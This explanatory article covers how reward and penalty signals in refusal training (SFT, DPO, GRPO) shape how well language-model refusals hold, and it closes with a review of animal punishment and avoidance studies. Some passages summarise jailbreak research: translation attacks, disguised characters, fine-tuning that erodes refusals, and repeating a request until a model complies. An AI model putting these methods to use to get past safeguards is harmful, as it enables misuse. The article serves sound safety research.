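# How reward and penalty signals in training affect how well AI refusals hold

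## Rewards, penalties and refusals: the basic ideas

A refusal is a response in which an AI model declines all or part of a request or action. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, refuse to help with weapons, fraud and similar harms largely because their developers trained them to. Developers can reward the model for refusing, penalise it for complying, or do both. Each approach makes refusals more common, but the choice could affect how well they hold when a user tries to persuade the model to comply, or when somebody trains the model further for another purpose.

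### How a model comes to refuse

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Each request therefore has many possible responses, some of them refusals, and the software usually chooses among them partly at random. When people say that a model refuses a request, they mean that refusals have nearly all of the probability. The probability of any other kind of response is often small but not zero.

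Training changes these probabilities by adjusting the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine them. Developers first train the model on large amounts of text, then move to post-training, which *WildTrace* (2026) describes as typically combining supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. For refusals, an important difference between these methods is whether they ever push the model away from a bad response.

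Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example responses. To teach refusals, developers mix ordinary requests and good answers with harmful requests and refusals. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which summarises earlier work, refusal examples often need to make up only about 5% of the mix for the model to reply safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. SFT uses no penalised examples. Because probabilities add up to one, making a refusal more likely must make some other responses less likely, but nothing in the method ensures that the harmful answer is one of them. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) trained a small model only on the preferred responses from a set of paired conversations and also tracked the rejected responses. Both became more likely, because the model had learned to produce dialogue of that general kind. The data covered helpfulness as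 well as harmlessness, so this result is about SFT in general and does not measure refusals specifically.

Preference optimisation trains on pairs of responses to the same request and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The best-known version is DPO, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced to learn from preferences without a separate reinforcement-learning stage. In safety training, the preferred response is a refusal, and the rejected response, which is penalised, is usually an answer that complies. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes such a recipe, in which the model itself wrote the preferred refusals after its developers instructed it to refuse. Lambert points out in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that DPO works on the gap between the two responses, and in practice both can become less likely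 as long as the rejected one falls further. Suppose a refusal drops from 20% to 15% while the harmful answer drops from 20% to 1%. The gap has widened, but 24 percentage points of probability have moved to responses that neither example covered. Hong and colleagues proposed ORPO, which keeps SFT's pull towards the preferred response and adds a small penalty for the rejected one.

In reinforcement learning (RL) the model produces its own responses, and each receives a reward signal, a number that may come from a person, a program or another model. Training then compares this number with a baseline, a reference reward that is often the average over several responses. In the simplest form that Lambert gives, the update is

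change in parameters ∝ (reward − baseline) × (direction that makes the response more likely).

If the bracket is positive, the response becomes more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. A penalty is any reward below the baseline, even if the reward itself is not negative. For example, GRPO is an RL method that scores several responses to one prompt and compares each with the group's average. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the original version also divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model answers a harmful request eight times, refusing six times for a reward of 1 and complying twice for a reward of 0. The average is 0.75, so each refusal is 0.25 above it and each harmful answer is 0.75 below. The update therefore makes compliance less likely, even though the developer gave no negative rewards. A scheme described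 as "rewarding refusals" may thus also contain penalties.

### Two meanings of "mixed signals"

People use "mixed signals" for two different arrangements. One is contrasting signals, which reward refusing and penalize complying with the same kind of request, so both make a refusal more likely. The standard case is a DPO pair with a refusal as the preferred response and a harmful answer as the rejected one.

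Signals are inconsistent when the same action in the same situation is sometimes rewarded and sometimes penalized. This can happen unintentionally, such as when two human raters disagree about the same reply, or when an automated grader misses one harmful answer in ten and rewards it. The signals then push the model's behavior in opposite directions, and the result depends on how often each occurs and how large it is.

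Some designs are consistent even though they look inconsistent. In *AlphaAlign*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reward refusals of harmful requests and penalise refusals of harmless ones. A model that can tell the two kinds of request apart can do well on both, but the signals conflict on requests where it can't. Even when a model could in principle satisfy two opposing goals, training it on both may be hard. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports unstable behaviour when the optimisation of two competing objectives was mismatched, which is a related problem but not strictly a test of inconsistent signals. Experiments on language models mostly concern contrasting signals. Animal research is a natural place to look for evidence on inconsistent ones, because an experimenter can punish an action every time or only occasionally, but applying the findings to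 language models requires a separate argument.

### A refusal and a learned aversion

A refusal is a single response, while a learned aversion is a trained tendency to avoid a kind of action across different wordings and settings. Refusals are one sign of a learned aversion. The word "aversion" here does not imply that the AI feels anything.

An example from OpenAI separates the two. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, gave the company's o3 model two prompts that asked for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. One read like an engineering exercise, and o3 answered it in full. The other sounded somewhat more like a request for help with an attack, and o3 refused. Anyone who had tried only the second prompt would have concluded that o3 avoids giving out this information, when what it avoided was a way of asking.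 (The alternative that Yuan and colleagues propose, safe-completions, bases the reward on what the answer contains.)

To tell a refusal from a learned aversion, a tester keeps the action the same and changes the rest. The wording is the easiest thing to change. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) uses groups of paraphrases that share one intent, so a switch between accepting and rejecting must come from the phrasing. A harder test changes the setting. Many models now work as agents, which act through tool calls (commands to other software). *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) examined harmful tool calls that models had made and found that in 33.6% of them the model had also written a genuine refusal in the same turn. An aversion to the action should have stopped the call too, so in these cases training had shaped little beyond the text.

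The converse test uses a request that looks dangerous but is harmless. A model with an aversion to the harmful action has no reason to refuse it, so a refusal suggests that the model is responding to how the request looks. The results of both tests are a matter of degree, since a model may refuse ten paraphrases of a harmful request and comply with the eleventh, or refuse when using one kind of tool and not another.

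### How to measure whether refusals hold

Persistence, which much of the literature calls robustness, is how much of a trained behaviour remains under pressure. That pressure can come from adversarial prompts, which are requests worded or arranged to get what the model would otherwise refuse. It can also come from further training, which, unlike prompting, changes the model's parameters and may be done with no harmful intent. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) cites findings that fine-tuning on entirely harmless data typically makes attacks much more successful, sometimes after as few as 100 examples. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), even training on school mathematics problems substantially weakened refusals, though less than training on harmful material did. A model could therefore resist every adversarial prompt in a test and still lose its refusals after a short round of fine-tuning. This could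 happen, for instance, if safety training had changed little beyond the first words of its responses, a weakness researchers call shallow alignment.

The usual measure of how well refusals hold is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that obtain the harmful response. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight kinds of attack on three open models and found that the rate depends heavily on who or what judges success. Attacks that translated requests into less widely used languages succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a program that looked for stock refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time according to a language model that judged whether the reply was specific and convincing. Many of the replies that the program counted as successes contained neither a refusal nor an answer, and one model had often just translated the request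 back into English.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) notes that a model that refuses every prompt gets a perfect attack success rate of zero. Such a model is useless, so testers also need the over-refusal rate, which *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) defines as the share of safe prompts that a model wholly or partly refuses. The over-refusal rate is not enough on its own either, because a model that never refuses scores perfectly on it.

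A model's refusal rate on harmful requests can be misleading without its refusal rate on harmless ones. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, sent models harmful and harmless requests on matching themes, and subtracted one refusal rate from the other to get what they call the harm gap. In plain text, the open model Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones, a gap of 0.82. When the researchers disguised the characters and added the instructions that normally accompany such an attack, it refused 99% of both. Its refusals no longer distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but a test with only harmful prompts would have recorded an improvement. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, refused fewer of the disguised harmful requests (91%) but only 30% of the harmless ones, so it was far better at telling them apart.

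Developers can also reduce successful attacks by accepting more refusals of safe prompts, or the reverse. *TRACE* (2026) presents a training method with an adjustable setting, the penalty radius. As this setting rose from its lowest to its highest value on Llama-3.1-8B, the average success rate of attacks spread over several turns fell from 31.32% to 23.63%, while refusals of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones rose from 12.15% to 47.52%. The original model had refused 5.48% of these safe prompts. Researchers who compare two training signals therefore need to check that the difference between them is not just this trade-off.

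### Rare failures and repeated tries

Even a sound pair of measurements can miss a failure that happens rarely. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request once in 1,000 tries. A test of 50 prompts, with one try each, has about a 95% chance of finding nothing, and the tester records an attack success rate of zero. But users can ask again. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in K tries is

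1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p = 0.001 and K = 100, this comes to about 9.5%. With 1,000 tries on the same model, it is about 63%.

Attack success rates from different studies may not be comparable, because some studies count one attempt per request and others count a request as broken if any of many attempts succeeds. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that the second rule lets a researcher improve almost any attack by repeating it.

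The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts often aren't. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that risk builds up at different speeds for near-duplicates, independent variations and attacks that adapt to earlier replies. Some requests are also more likely to succeed than others. If one prompt in 1,000 always works and the others never do, refusals still fail at an average rate of one in 1,000, but repeating a randomly chosen prompt 100 times succeeds only 0.1% of the time, while trying 100 different prompts succeeds 10% of the time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore estimate a separate probability for each query. They find that much of the risk often comes from the few worst queries, and that the way the highest probabilities grow in a small test can be used to forecast failures among many more queries. When they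 used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, their estimates for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether repeating a request would get past the refusals of Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023. When they made each of 50 requests once, without any disguise, their judges counted none of the responses as harmful. When they made each request 100 times, at an ordinary setting for randomness, the model gave at least one harmful response to half of the requests, according to the language-model judge. They describe the refusals as "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion". The result may be too high, because the judge also had 100 chances per request to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe replies would flag at least one of 100 safe replies about 63% of the time. Some of the replies were also incoherent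 or beside the point. The true share of requests that got past the refusals may well be lower than half, but a single refusal per request could not have shown whether the model would keep refusing.

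## What the mathematics of reward and penalty predicts

In simple cases, rewarding refusals and penalising harmful answers have exactly the same average effect on a model. Differences come from practical features of training, such as the small number of responses used in each update, and some of these features matter more once harmful answers have become rare.

### The update for a single response

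Suppose a model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.6, gives partial help with probability 0.3 and gives full help with probability 0.1. The model computes these probabilities from scores called logits. It takes the exponential of each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

GRPO is a policy-gradient method. In such methods the model produces a response a, and the training process gives it an advantage A, which in the simplest case is its reward minus the baseline. The score of each response j then changes by

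ηA(1[j = a] − p_j),

where η is the step size, p_j is the current probability of response j, and 1[j = a] is 1 for the response that the model produced and 0 for the others. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, derive the same pattern for the last layer of a language model, where the alternatives are single tokens instead of whole responses.

Suppose the model gives full help and receives an advantage of −1. The score for full help falls by η(1 − 0.1), or 0.9η. The score for refusing rises by 0.6η and the score for partial help by 0.3η, even though partial help may be harmful too. A penalty raises the scores of the other responses in proportion to how likely they already were, and contains no information about which of them should replace the penalised response.

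An answer's probability can fall even when its score rises, because it also depends on the other scores. Here the score for refusing rises fastest. For a small step, the probability of refusing rises by about 0.144η, while partial help falls by 0.018η and full help by 0.126η. This good result depends on the model having preferred refusals to begin with. If partial help had started at 0.6 and refusal at 0.3, the same penalty would have made partial help more likely and refusals slightly rarer. A developer who penalised only the worst answers could end up with a model that gives weaker versions of them.

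A reward is more specific than a penalty. If the model refuses and receives an advantage of +1, the score for refusing rises by 0.4η, and the scores for partial and full help fall by 0.3η and 0.1η.

### Two schemes with the same average effect

A reward-only scheme gives 1 for a refusal and 0 for any other response, while a penalty-only scheme gives 0 for a refusal and −1 for any other response. Neither scheme subtracts a baseline. The table shows how the scores for refusal, partial help and full help change, in that order and in units of η.

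| The model produces | Probability | Rewards of 1 and 0 | Rewards of 0 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.6 | +0.4, −0.3, −0.1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Partial help | 0.3 | 0, 0, 0 | +0.6, −0.7, +0.1 |
| Full help | 0.1 | 0, 0, 0 | +0.6, +0.3, −0.9 |
| Average | | +0.24, −0.18, −0.06 | +0.24, −0.18, −0.06 |

The averages match because the second scheme is the first with 1 subtracted from every reward. Adding a constant c to every reward adds ηc(1[j = a] − p_j) to the change in the score of response j. The model produces response j with probability p_j, so 1[j = a] is p_j on average and the extra term averages to zero. Decugis and colleagues use this to show that several published training methods, including one that learns only from successes, have the same objective and differ only in their baselines.

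It does matter which responses share a reward. A scheme that gives −1 for full help and 0 for both refusal and partial help changes the average scores by +0.06η, +0.03η and −0.09η, so the score for partial help now rises. Any difference in results between this scheme and the earlier one would come from how each treats partial help. Someone who described this scheme as "penalising compliance" and the earlier one as "rewarding refusals" could wrongly conclude that penalties work differently from rewards.

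### Where the two schemes come apart

The equality holds for the average over everything the model might produce, but training uses a limited sample. For example, a model might refuse 99% of the time and give a harmful answer 1% of the time. With a reward of 1 for refusals and 0 for harmful answers, each refusal raises the score for refusing by 0.01η, and harmful answers change nothing. With 0 for refusals and −1 for harmful answers, each harmful answer raises that score by 0.99η, and refusals change nothing. Both average 0.0099η per response. However, there is about a 60% chance that a sample of 50 responses will include no harmful answer, in which case the penalties have no effect.

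Developers usually use a baseline close to the average reward, to make updates less noisy. Decugis and colleagues point out that the average is the least noisy choice only if successes and failures move the model by similar amounts. In this example a harmful answer moves it 99 times as far as a refusal with the same advantage, and for rewards of 1 and 0 their formula gives a best baseline of 0.01, when the average reward is 0.99. (The gap would be smaller in a real model, which can word a refusal in many ways.)

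A baseline affects how quickly the learner commits to an action, as well as how noisy its updates are. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) compared two equally noisy baselines, set half a point above and half a point below the value that minimises noise. Their learner chose between three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0, and started with most of its probability on the worst. Some of the 15 runs with the lower baseline got stuck on the second-best action, while all the runs with the higher one reached the best. A low baseline makes most actions count as better than expected, so the learner tends to repeat whatever it tried, whereas a high baseline pushes it towards actions it has not just tried. Chung and colleagues mainly used natural policy gradient, which makes much larger updates for rare actions, but they saw similar behaviour with ordinary policy gradient. *The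 Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) takes up the idea that slowing the learner's commitment may matter more than reducing noise.

Rewards of 1 and 0 amount to using a low baseline. In refusal training, they would never reinforce a harmful answer, because harmful answers get 0, but they might make the model settle early on a few ways of refusing. This is an inference from very simple problems, not a finding about language models.

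Another difference appears when training reuses responses from an older copy of the model, as it often does to save time. In the coding experiments by Decugis and colleagues, responses could be up to 30 updates old. Suppose the older copy had the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the current model has 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. If training treats the old responses as new, rewards of 1 and 0 raise the score for refusing by 0.12η on average, while rewards of 0 and −1 raise it by 0.32η. The effect of the constant difference between the two schemes no longer averages to zero, because the responses still occur at the old rates. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) both show that lowering the baseline here is the same as adding a term that makes the model imitate its older copy. In the example, the older copy refused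 less often, so imitating it slows progress under rewards of 1 and 0.

Training can correct for this by weighting each old response according to how much more or less likely it has become. GRPO and the older method PPO do this for each token, but they also limit the effect of the weights, which is called clipping. With a common setting of 0.2, training stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by 20%, or down once it has fallen by 20%. Adding a constant to the rewards can turn a push up into a push down, which changes the limit that applies. Clipping also helps balance the upward and downward pushes, according to *ASymPO* (2026), and old responses can upset that balance and make training unstable.

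The last difference comes from the optimiser, the procedure that turns these raw changes into changes in the parameters. Most developers use one called Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter, so a tiny but consistent push can have a large effect. Decugis and colleagues studied how this affects tokens that the model did not produce. When the penalties in a batch outweigh the rewards, all of these tokens get a slight push upwards, which Adam enlarges, and the model's choices become more random. When rewards outweigh penalties, the reverse happens. They proved this only for a simplified version of Adam, but the results of their training runs fit it. In unbalanced runs, the main change to the last layer had the same sign for more than 99.9% of the vocabulary, including Russian and Thai words irrelevant to the coding tasks. If the same thing happened in refusal training, heavy penalties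 could slightly raise the probability of words that begin a harmful answer, along with everything else the model rarely writes.

### Learning only from mistakes

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, compared rewards and penalties in training on mathematics. (They use "negative reinforcement" to mean penalties, whereas psychologists use it to mean the removal of something unpleasant.) They trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on 7,500 problems, with eight attempts at each problem per round. Correct attempts earned +1 and wrong ones −1. One version of each model learned only from its correct attempts, and another only from its wrong ones.

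They measured pass@k, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. A high pass@1 means that the model is usually right, while pass@256 also gives credit for rare successes. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had these scores on the test problems from the same collection:

| Training | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 |
| Correct attempts only | 74.1 | 91.2 |
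| Wrong attempts only | 75.7 | 96.9 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 |
| Both, with correct attempts at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 |

The model that learned only from mistakes, with no reward for right answers, did almost as well as the one trained with GRPO. Learning only from correct attempts also improved pass@1, but the model could no longer solve some problems that the original model occasionally solved. Results varied by test and model. On the 2025 problems from AIME, a difficult American competition, training on correct attempts gave the best pass@1, at 11.6% against 10.0% for wrong attempts. Zhu and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode off. Training it on correct attempts did not help, while training it on mistakes brought pass@1 to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it reaches with reasoning on.

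Zhu and colleagues explain the results by analyzing single tokens. A reward raises the probability of the token that the model chose and lowers the probability of every alternative, including other correct ones. A penalty lowers the probability of the chosen token and raises the alternatives in proportion to their existing probabilities, so the tokens that were already likely gain the most. The penalties for a mistake stop once the model stops making it.

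Their formulas have the same form as the update above, except that they multiply each change by the probability of the chosen token. But the training loss they list divides by the token's probability at the time the model produced it, which cancels that factor at the first update. A mistaken token with a probability of 1% therefore gets nearly the full penalty, instead of about a hundredth of it.

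The results seem to contradict the equality between the two schemes. Zhu and colleagues switched off the step that subtracts the average reward, so one version used rewards of 1 and 0 and the other used 0 and −1. From the same starting model, the two versions' average updates should have pointed in the same direction.

One likely explanation is that Zhu and colleagues' token analysis follows a single attempt, while the equality applies to an average over many. A correct but unusual solution loses a little probability each time the model is rewarded for a common solution, and gains a lot when the model happens to produce the unusual one. Over enough attempts, the gains outweigh the losses. With only eight attempts at a time, the unusual solution may never come up, in which case the model gradually loses it. Zhu and colleagues also made several updates from each batch of attempts, so clipping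 and slightly old responses could have contributed.

Decugis and colleagues predict that a model trained only on successes will lose variety and that one trained mainly on penalties will drift over a long run. Their account also fits the results of Zhu and colleagues, who saw performance fall after hundreds of updates on mistakes alone, but not when they kept some reward for correct attempts. Neither study separated the possible causes of this fall, so how much each contributed can only be inferred.

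The best all-round method in the table gives correct attempts a small weight. *AGPO* (2026) describes it as a reward of +0.1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Because there are only two rewards, this is equivalent to using ordinary rewards of 1 and 0 with a high baseline of about 0.91 and a slightly larger step, so the goal is unchanged.

Later researchers agree that the balance matters but disagree on what it should be. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) finds that positive examples sharpen what a model already does right, that negative ones encourage exploration, and that training needs both. Decugis and colleagues recommend starting with equal weight on each side and adding weight to failures only if the model's responses become too uniform. When they doubled the weight of failures throughout training, a 7-billion-parameter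 model solved 35.7% of coding problems in one attempt, compared with 37.4% with equal weights, a difference within the margin of error. *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) compares GRPO with a simpler method and finds that GRPO's penalties reduce randomness faster, while its rewards help to preserve it. GRPO's weighting can explain this apparent reversal of the usual account. It gives extra weight to whichever outcome is rare in a group, and penalising a rare response concentrates probability on the common ones, as the example with three responses showed.

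All of this work is on mathematics and programming, and the results may not carry over to refusals. One correct answer in 256 attempts is a success in mathematics, but one harmful answer in 256 attempts is a failure for refusals, so the variety that penalties preserved may be unwelcome. A more relevant measure is how often all of a model's attempts are right. Zhu and colleagues found that this changed the ranking, with the model that learned only from correct attempts having the highest share of training problems on which all eight attempts were correct.

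Penalties also rely on the model having a good alternative. Zhu and colleagues chose models that already knew a lot of mathematics, and say their method suits such models. If a model has not yet learned to refuse, its next most likely response may be another harmful answer. Their results therefore give little support to the general claim that prohibitions work better than encouragement.

### Why the signal fades as refusals improve

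Refusal training with GRPO also gives the model less to learn from as it succeeds. If all the responses in a group receive the same reward, none is above or below the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Suppose that a model complies with a harmful request 1% of the time and that each group has eight responses. The chance that all eight are refusals is 0.99^8, or about 92%, so the model can learn about that request only from the remaining 8% of groups.

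If compliance falls to one in 1,000, only about one group in 125 contains a harmful answer, so the training signal almost disappears. But a persistent user could still get past the refusals, as the earlier calculation for repeated tries showed.

Some of this fading would happen without GRPO. If p is the probability of refusing and there are only two outcomes, the average update is proportional to p(1 − p), whatever the baseline. That is 0.24 when the model refuses 60% of the time, 0.0099 at 99% and about 0.001 at 99.9%. GRPO also treats success and failure alike when every answer in a group has the same outcome. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) points out that a group of eight harmful answers gives the same zero advantages as a group of eight safe ones. A model that always complies therefore gets no training signal towards refusing.

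An average compliance rate may not show which of these problems a developer has. If 2% of prompts get harmful answers half the time and the rest never do, the average is 1%, and more than 99% of the groups for that 2% contain both harmful and harmless responses. If 1% of prompts always get harmful answers and the rest never do, the average is also 1%, but GRPO gets no training signal from any of them. The signal is strongest for prompts that succeed about half the time, which is a reason to train on attacks that often work but sometimes fail.

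*CHASE* (2026) reports both problems in practice. In its refusal training with GRPO, the model mostly refused one set of prompts and mostly complied with another, and neither set produced much signal. The remedy was a second stage of SFT on the model's own good refusals, with refusals from another source for prompts it had never refused. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) proves that unanimous groups contribute nothing to the update and gives this as a reason to leave such prompts out. Leaving them out saves computation, but the model most needs to change on prompts that always get harmful answers, so those prompts need another kind of training.

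Unanimous groups are also common in mathematics, where He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, found that they left 28–45% of training batches without a useful signal. Across 245 training runs, those with more of these batches early on tended to finish with lower accuracy. To fix this, they include invented reward values in the group's average. If every real answer is wrong, the invented values are higher, so the wrong answers fall below the average and become less likely. If every real answer is right, the invented values are lower, so the right answers become more likely. This raised accuracy by four to six percentage points over ordinary GRPO. The same approach could in principle separate groups of refusals from groups of harmful answers, although He and colleagues tested it on mathematics.

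### When the size of a penalty matters

Increasing the penalty to make up for the rarity of harmful answers may have no effect in ordinary GRPO. Suppose that seven of eight responses are refusals with a reward of 0, and the other is a harmful answer with a reward of −1. The average is −0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331. After GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, each refusal has an advantage of about +0.38 and the harmful answer has an advantage of about −2.65. If the harmful answer instead has a reward of −10, the differences from the average and the standard deviation are both ten times as large, so the advantages are the same. Versions of GRPO that do not divide by the standard deviation would make an update ten times as large for that group.

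The size of the penalty starts to matter when a group contains other rewards. Suppose that six responses are refusals with a reward of 1, one gives partial help and gets 0.5, and one gives full help and is worth either −1 or −10:

| Response | Advantage with a penalty of −1 | Advantage with a penalty of −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Each refusal | +0.47 | +0.40 |
| Partial help | −0.28 | +0.26 |
| Full help | −2.56 | −2.64 |

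The larger penalty barely changes the advantage of full help, but it lowers the average so much that partial help moves from below the average to above it. Training then encourages partial help. A developer who increases the penalty to make the model stricter could therefore make it more willing to give partial answers.

The same problem can arise when developers add separate rewards, for example for safety and for clear writing, because a very large safety penalty can hide differences in the other reward. *GDPO* (2026) proposes normalising each reward within the group before adding them, which preserves more of these differences. With this method, if the safety reward has only two possible values, the raw size of the penalty again has no effect, and developers control the importance of safety through the weight of its reward in the sum.

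### Choosing which answers to penalise

The choice of bad examples may matter as much as the size of the penalty. Penalising a harmful answer that has a probability of 0.001 can remove at most 0.1 percentage points from the total probability of harmful answers. Among the model's other responses, the rest of the update only makes the likely ones more likely relative to the unlikely ones.

Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, tested whether models learn more from more convincing mistakes. They trained a separate model to write solutions that looked well reasoned but reached the wrong answer to mathematics problems. It earned high rewards when its answer was wrong but a second model rated its reasoning as good, and lost reward if it ignored the required format. They then used its solutions as the rejected responses in DPO, paired with correct solutions from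 the model they wanted to improve. The results were an average of 2.03% better than RL alone. Of the kinds of bad example they compared, only these improved on RL for all three models. This suggests that the choice of mistakes mattered, although the gain was small.

In refusal training, the nearest equivalent to a convincing mistake may be an answer that opens with a warning and then gives most of the harmful information. If the rejected responses are all blatantly harmful, a model could learn to avoid their style but still provide the harmful information. Pairing a good refusal with a rejected answer that sounds cautious but is harmful would penalise the content more directly. It would also penalise partial help, which is missed when only full help counts as a violation. Di and colleagues did not test refusals, so it is not known whether the benefit carries over to them.

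## What animal experiments on punishment and avoidance found

The idea that punishment leaves lasting aversions comes from animal research, most of it from the 1930s to the 1960s. Some animals kept avoiding a shock for hundreds of trials after the experimenters had switched it off, while others returned to a punished action within days. The difference depended partly on how strong the shock was and whether the animal ever found out that the danger had gone.

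### Avoidance that outlasts the shock

In avoidance training, a warning signal comes a few seconds before a shock, and the animal can prevent the shock by acting in time. In 1953 Solomon, Kamin and Wynne reported on dogs that had learned to jump over a barrier when a buzzer sounded. The experimenters then turned the shock off for good, but the dogs kept jumping. Melzack (1954), in *The Effects of Early Experience on the Emotional Responses to Pain*, summarises the experiment and reports no change in the jumping over 200 test trials. Most learned responses fade when their consequences stop, which psychologists call extinction. For example, animals stop salivating at a signal for food after it comes several times without food (Wyrwicka, 1980, *Mechanisms of Motivation in Avoidance Behavior*).

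The psychologist O. H. Mowrer's theory, the leading one at the time, was that an animal first learns to fear the signal and then learns whatever action relieves the fear. But about ten trials after the dogs had learned to jump, they were jumping before the bodily signs of fear appeared, and most kept jumping long after those signs had gone. *Avoidance learning* (2015), a review of such theories, treats this as one of the strongest criticisms of Mowrer's account, because an action that depends on fear should stop when the fear does.

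Solomon and Wynne suggested that a quick jump prevents the fear as well as the shock. Because the dog never sits through the buzzer, it can't tell whether its jump prevented a shock or the equipment was off, so it never learns that the buzzer has become harmless.

If animals keep avoiding because they never learn that the shocks have stopped, making them stay should end the avoidance. Wyrwicka describes several tests of this. When Solomon's group blocked the way with a glass barrier, the dogs stopped jumping while it was in place but jumped again once it was removed. Baum kept animals on the metal grid for a few minutes without shocks, and their avoidance then faded rapidly, although a later experimenter found that this did not always work. Fonberg let dogs respond but left the warning signal on until they had stopped responding for ten seconds. After four sessions, or 46 trials, the dogs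 stopped responding completely. Wyrwicka concludes that animals keep avoiding partly because the action normally ends the unpleasant signal, so missing information may not be the whole explanation.

*A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* (2024) compares rats that could avoid shocks with rats that had no control over them. After the shocks stopped, fear of the warning tone faded to a similar extent in both groups in all three experiments. It faded even in the two experiments where a safe platform was still available, which is difficult to reconcile with the idea that avoidance preserves fear.

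### How an untested belief survives

A standard learning rule shows why a lack of experience can preserve an aversion. Song, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference*, use it to model how rats learn about shocks:

change in V = η(x − V).

Here V is the expected chance of a shock, x is 1 if a shock comes and 0 if it doesn't, and η is the learning rate. Suppose an animal is certain that staying put brings a shock, so V = 1, and that η = 0.2. Each time it stays and nothing happens, V falls by a fifth, to about 0.33 after five safe stays and 0.11 after ten. If it stays on only one trial in 100, ten safe stays take about 1,000 trials. If it never stays, V remains at 1.

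Animals may eventually stop avoiding a shock that no longer comes. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* compares a reinforcement-learning simulation with results from rodents, which got faster at avoiding over the first 20 trials after the shocks had stopped. By 270 trials, they were staying past the time when the shock used to come. The simulated agent also stopped avoiding after enough trials, in a model where each jump carried a small penalty. 200 trials may have been too few to see Solomon's dogs stop, though the species and procedures differ.

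How long avoidance lasts also depends on how the animal was trained. According to Wyrwicka, training with a strong shock soon after the signal produced avoidance that lasted for months, but avoidance trained with a weak shock after a long delay disappeared after several signals without a shock.

### Punished behaviour can return

The dogs had learned to do something to prevent a shock. Punishing an animal for something it already does for food often has a less durable effect. Estes (1967), in *Outline of a Theory of Punishment*, describes 1944 experiments in which rats had learned to press a lever for food. In one experiment, Estes stopped the food and, for 40 minutes, gave two groups of rats a shock for every press. A third group received neither food nor shocks. Over the next four days, with no more shocks, the third group pressed less and less, while the punished rats partly or fully resumed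 pressing. One punished group even overtook the unpunished rats, but this may be because it had had five hours of food training, compared with their one.

Estes thought that the shocks had made the rats afraid of the box, and that this fear suppressed pressing without removing the habit. In another experiment, some of the rats spent two hours in the box after punishment, with the lever removed. When the lever was returned, their pressing recovered much faster than that of rats that had stayed out of the box. Shocks that were unrelated to pressing also suppressed it, but they may be less effective, because Brown and Kent (1965) found much greater suppression when the shock depended on the rat's response.

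In 1966, Azrin and Holz offered another explanation for Estes's result, which *Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment* (Shahan, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) revisits. Estes gave shocks only while there was no food, so the shocks could have worked as a signal that pressing would not produce food. The end of the shocks would then have given the rats a reason to try again. If so, the recovery in pressing is poor evidence that punishment in general has only temporary effects.

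The effects of stronger punishment can last much longer. *Punishment* (Solomon, 1964) reviewed experiments in which rats, cats and dogs received shocks for actions that had earned them rewards. At about 0.1 milliamperes, the animals did little more than notice the shock. Stronger currents suppressed the action temporarily and partially, and at about 4 milliamperes the animals stopped completely, with no observable recovery. In *Punishment Inhibits an Instrumental Response in Hooded Rats* (1962), hungry rats that had been punished for pressing a lever did not press it again for two weeks. When the experimenters increased the time without food from 23 hours to 47 and then 71, only one of four rats resumed.

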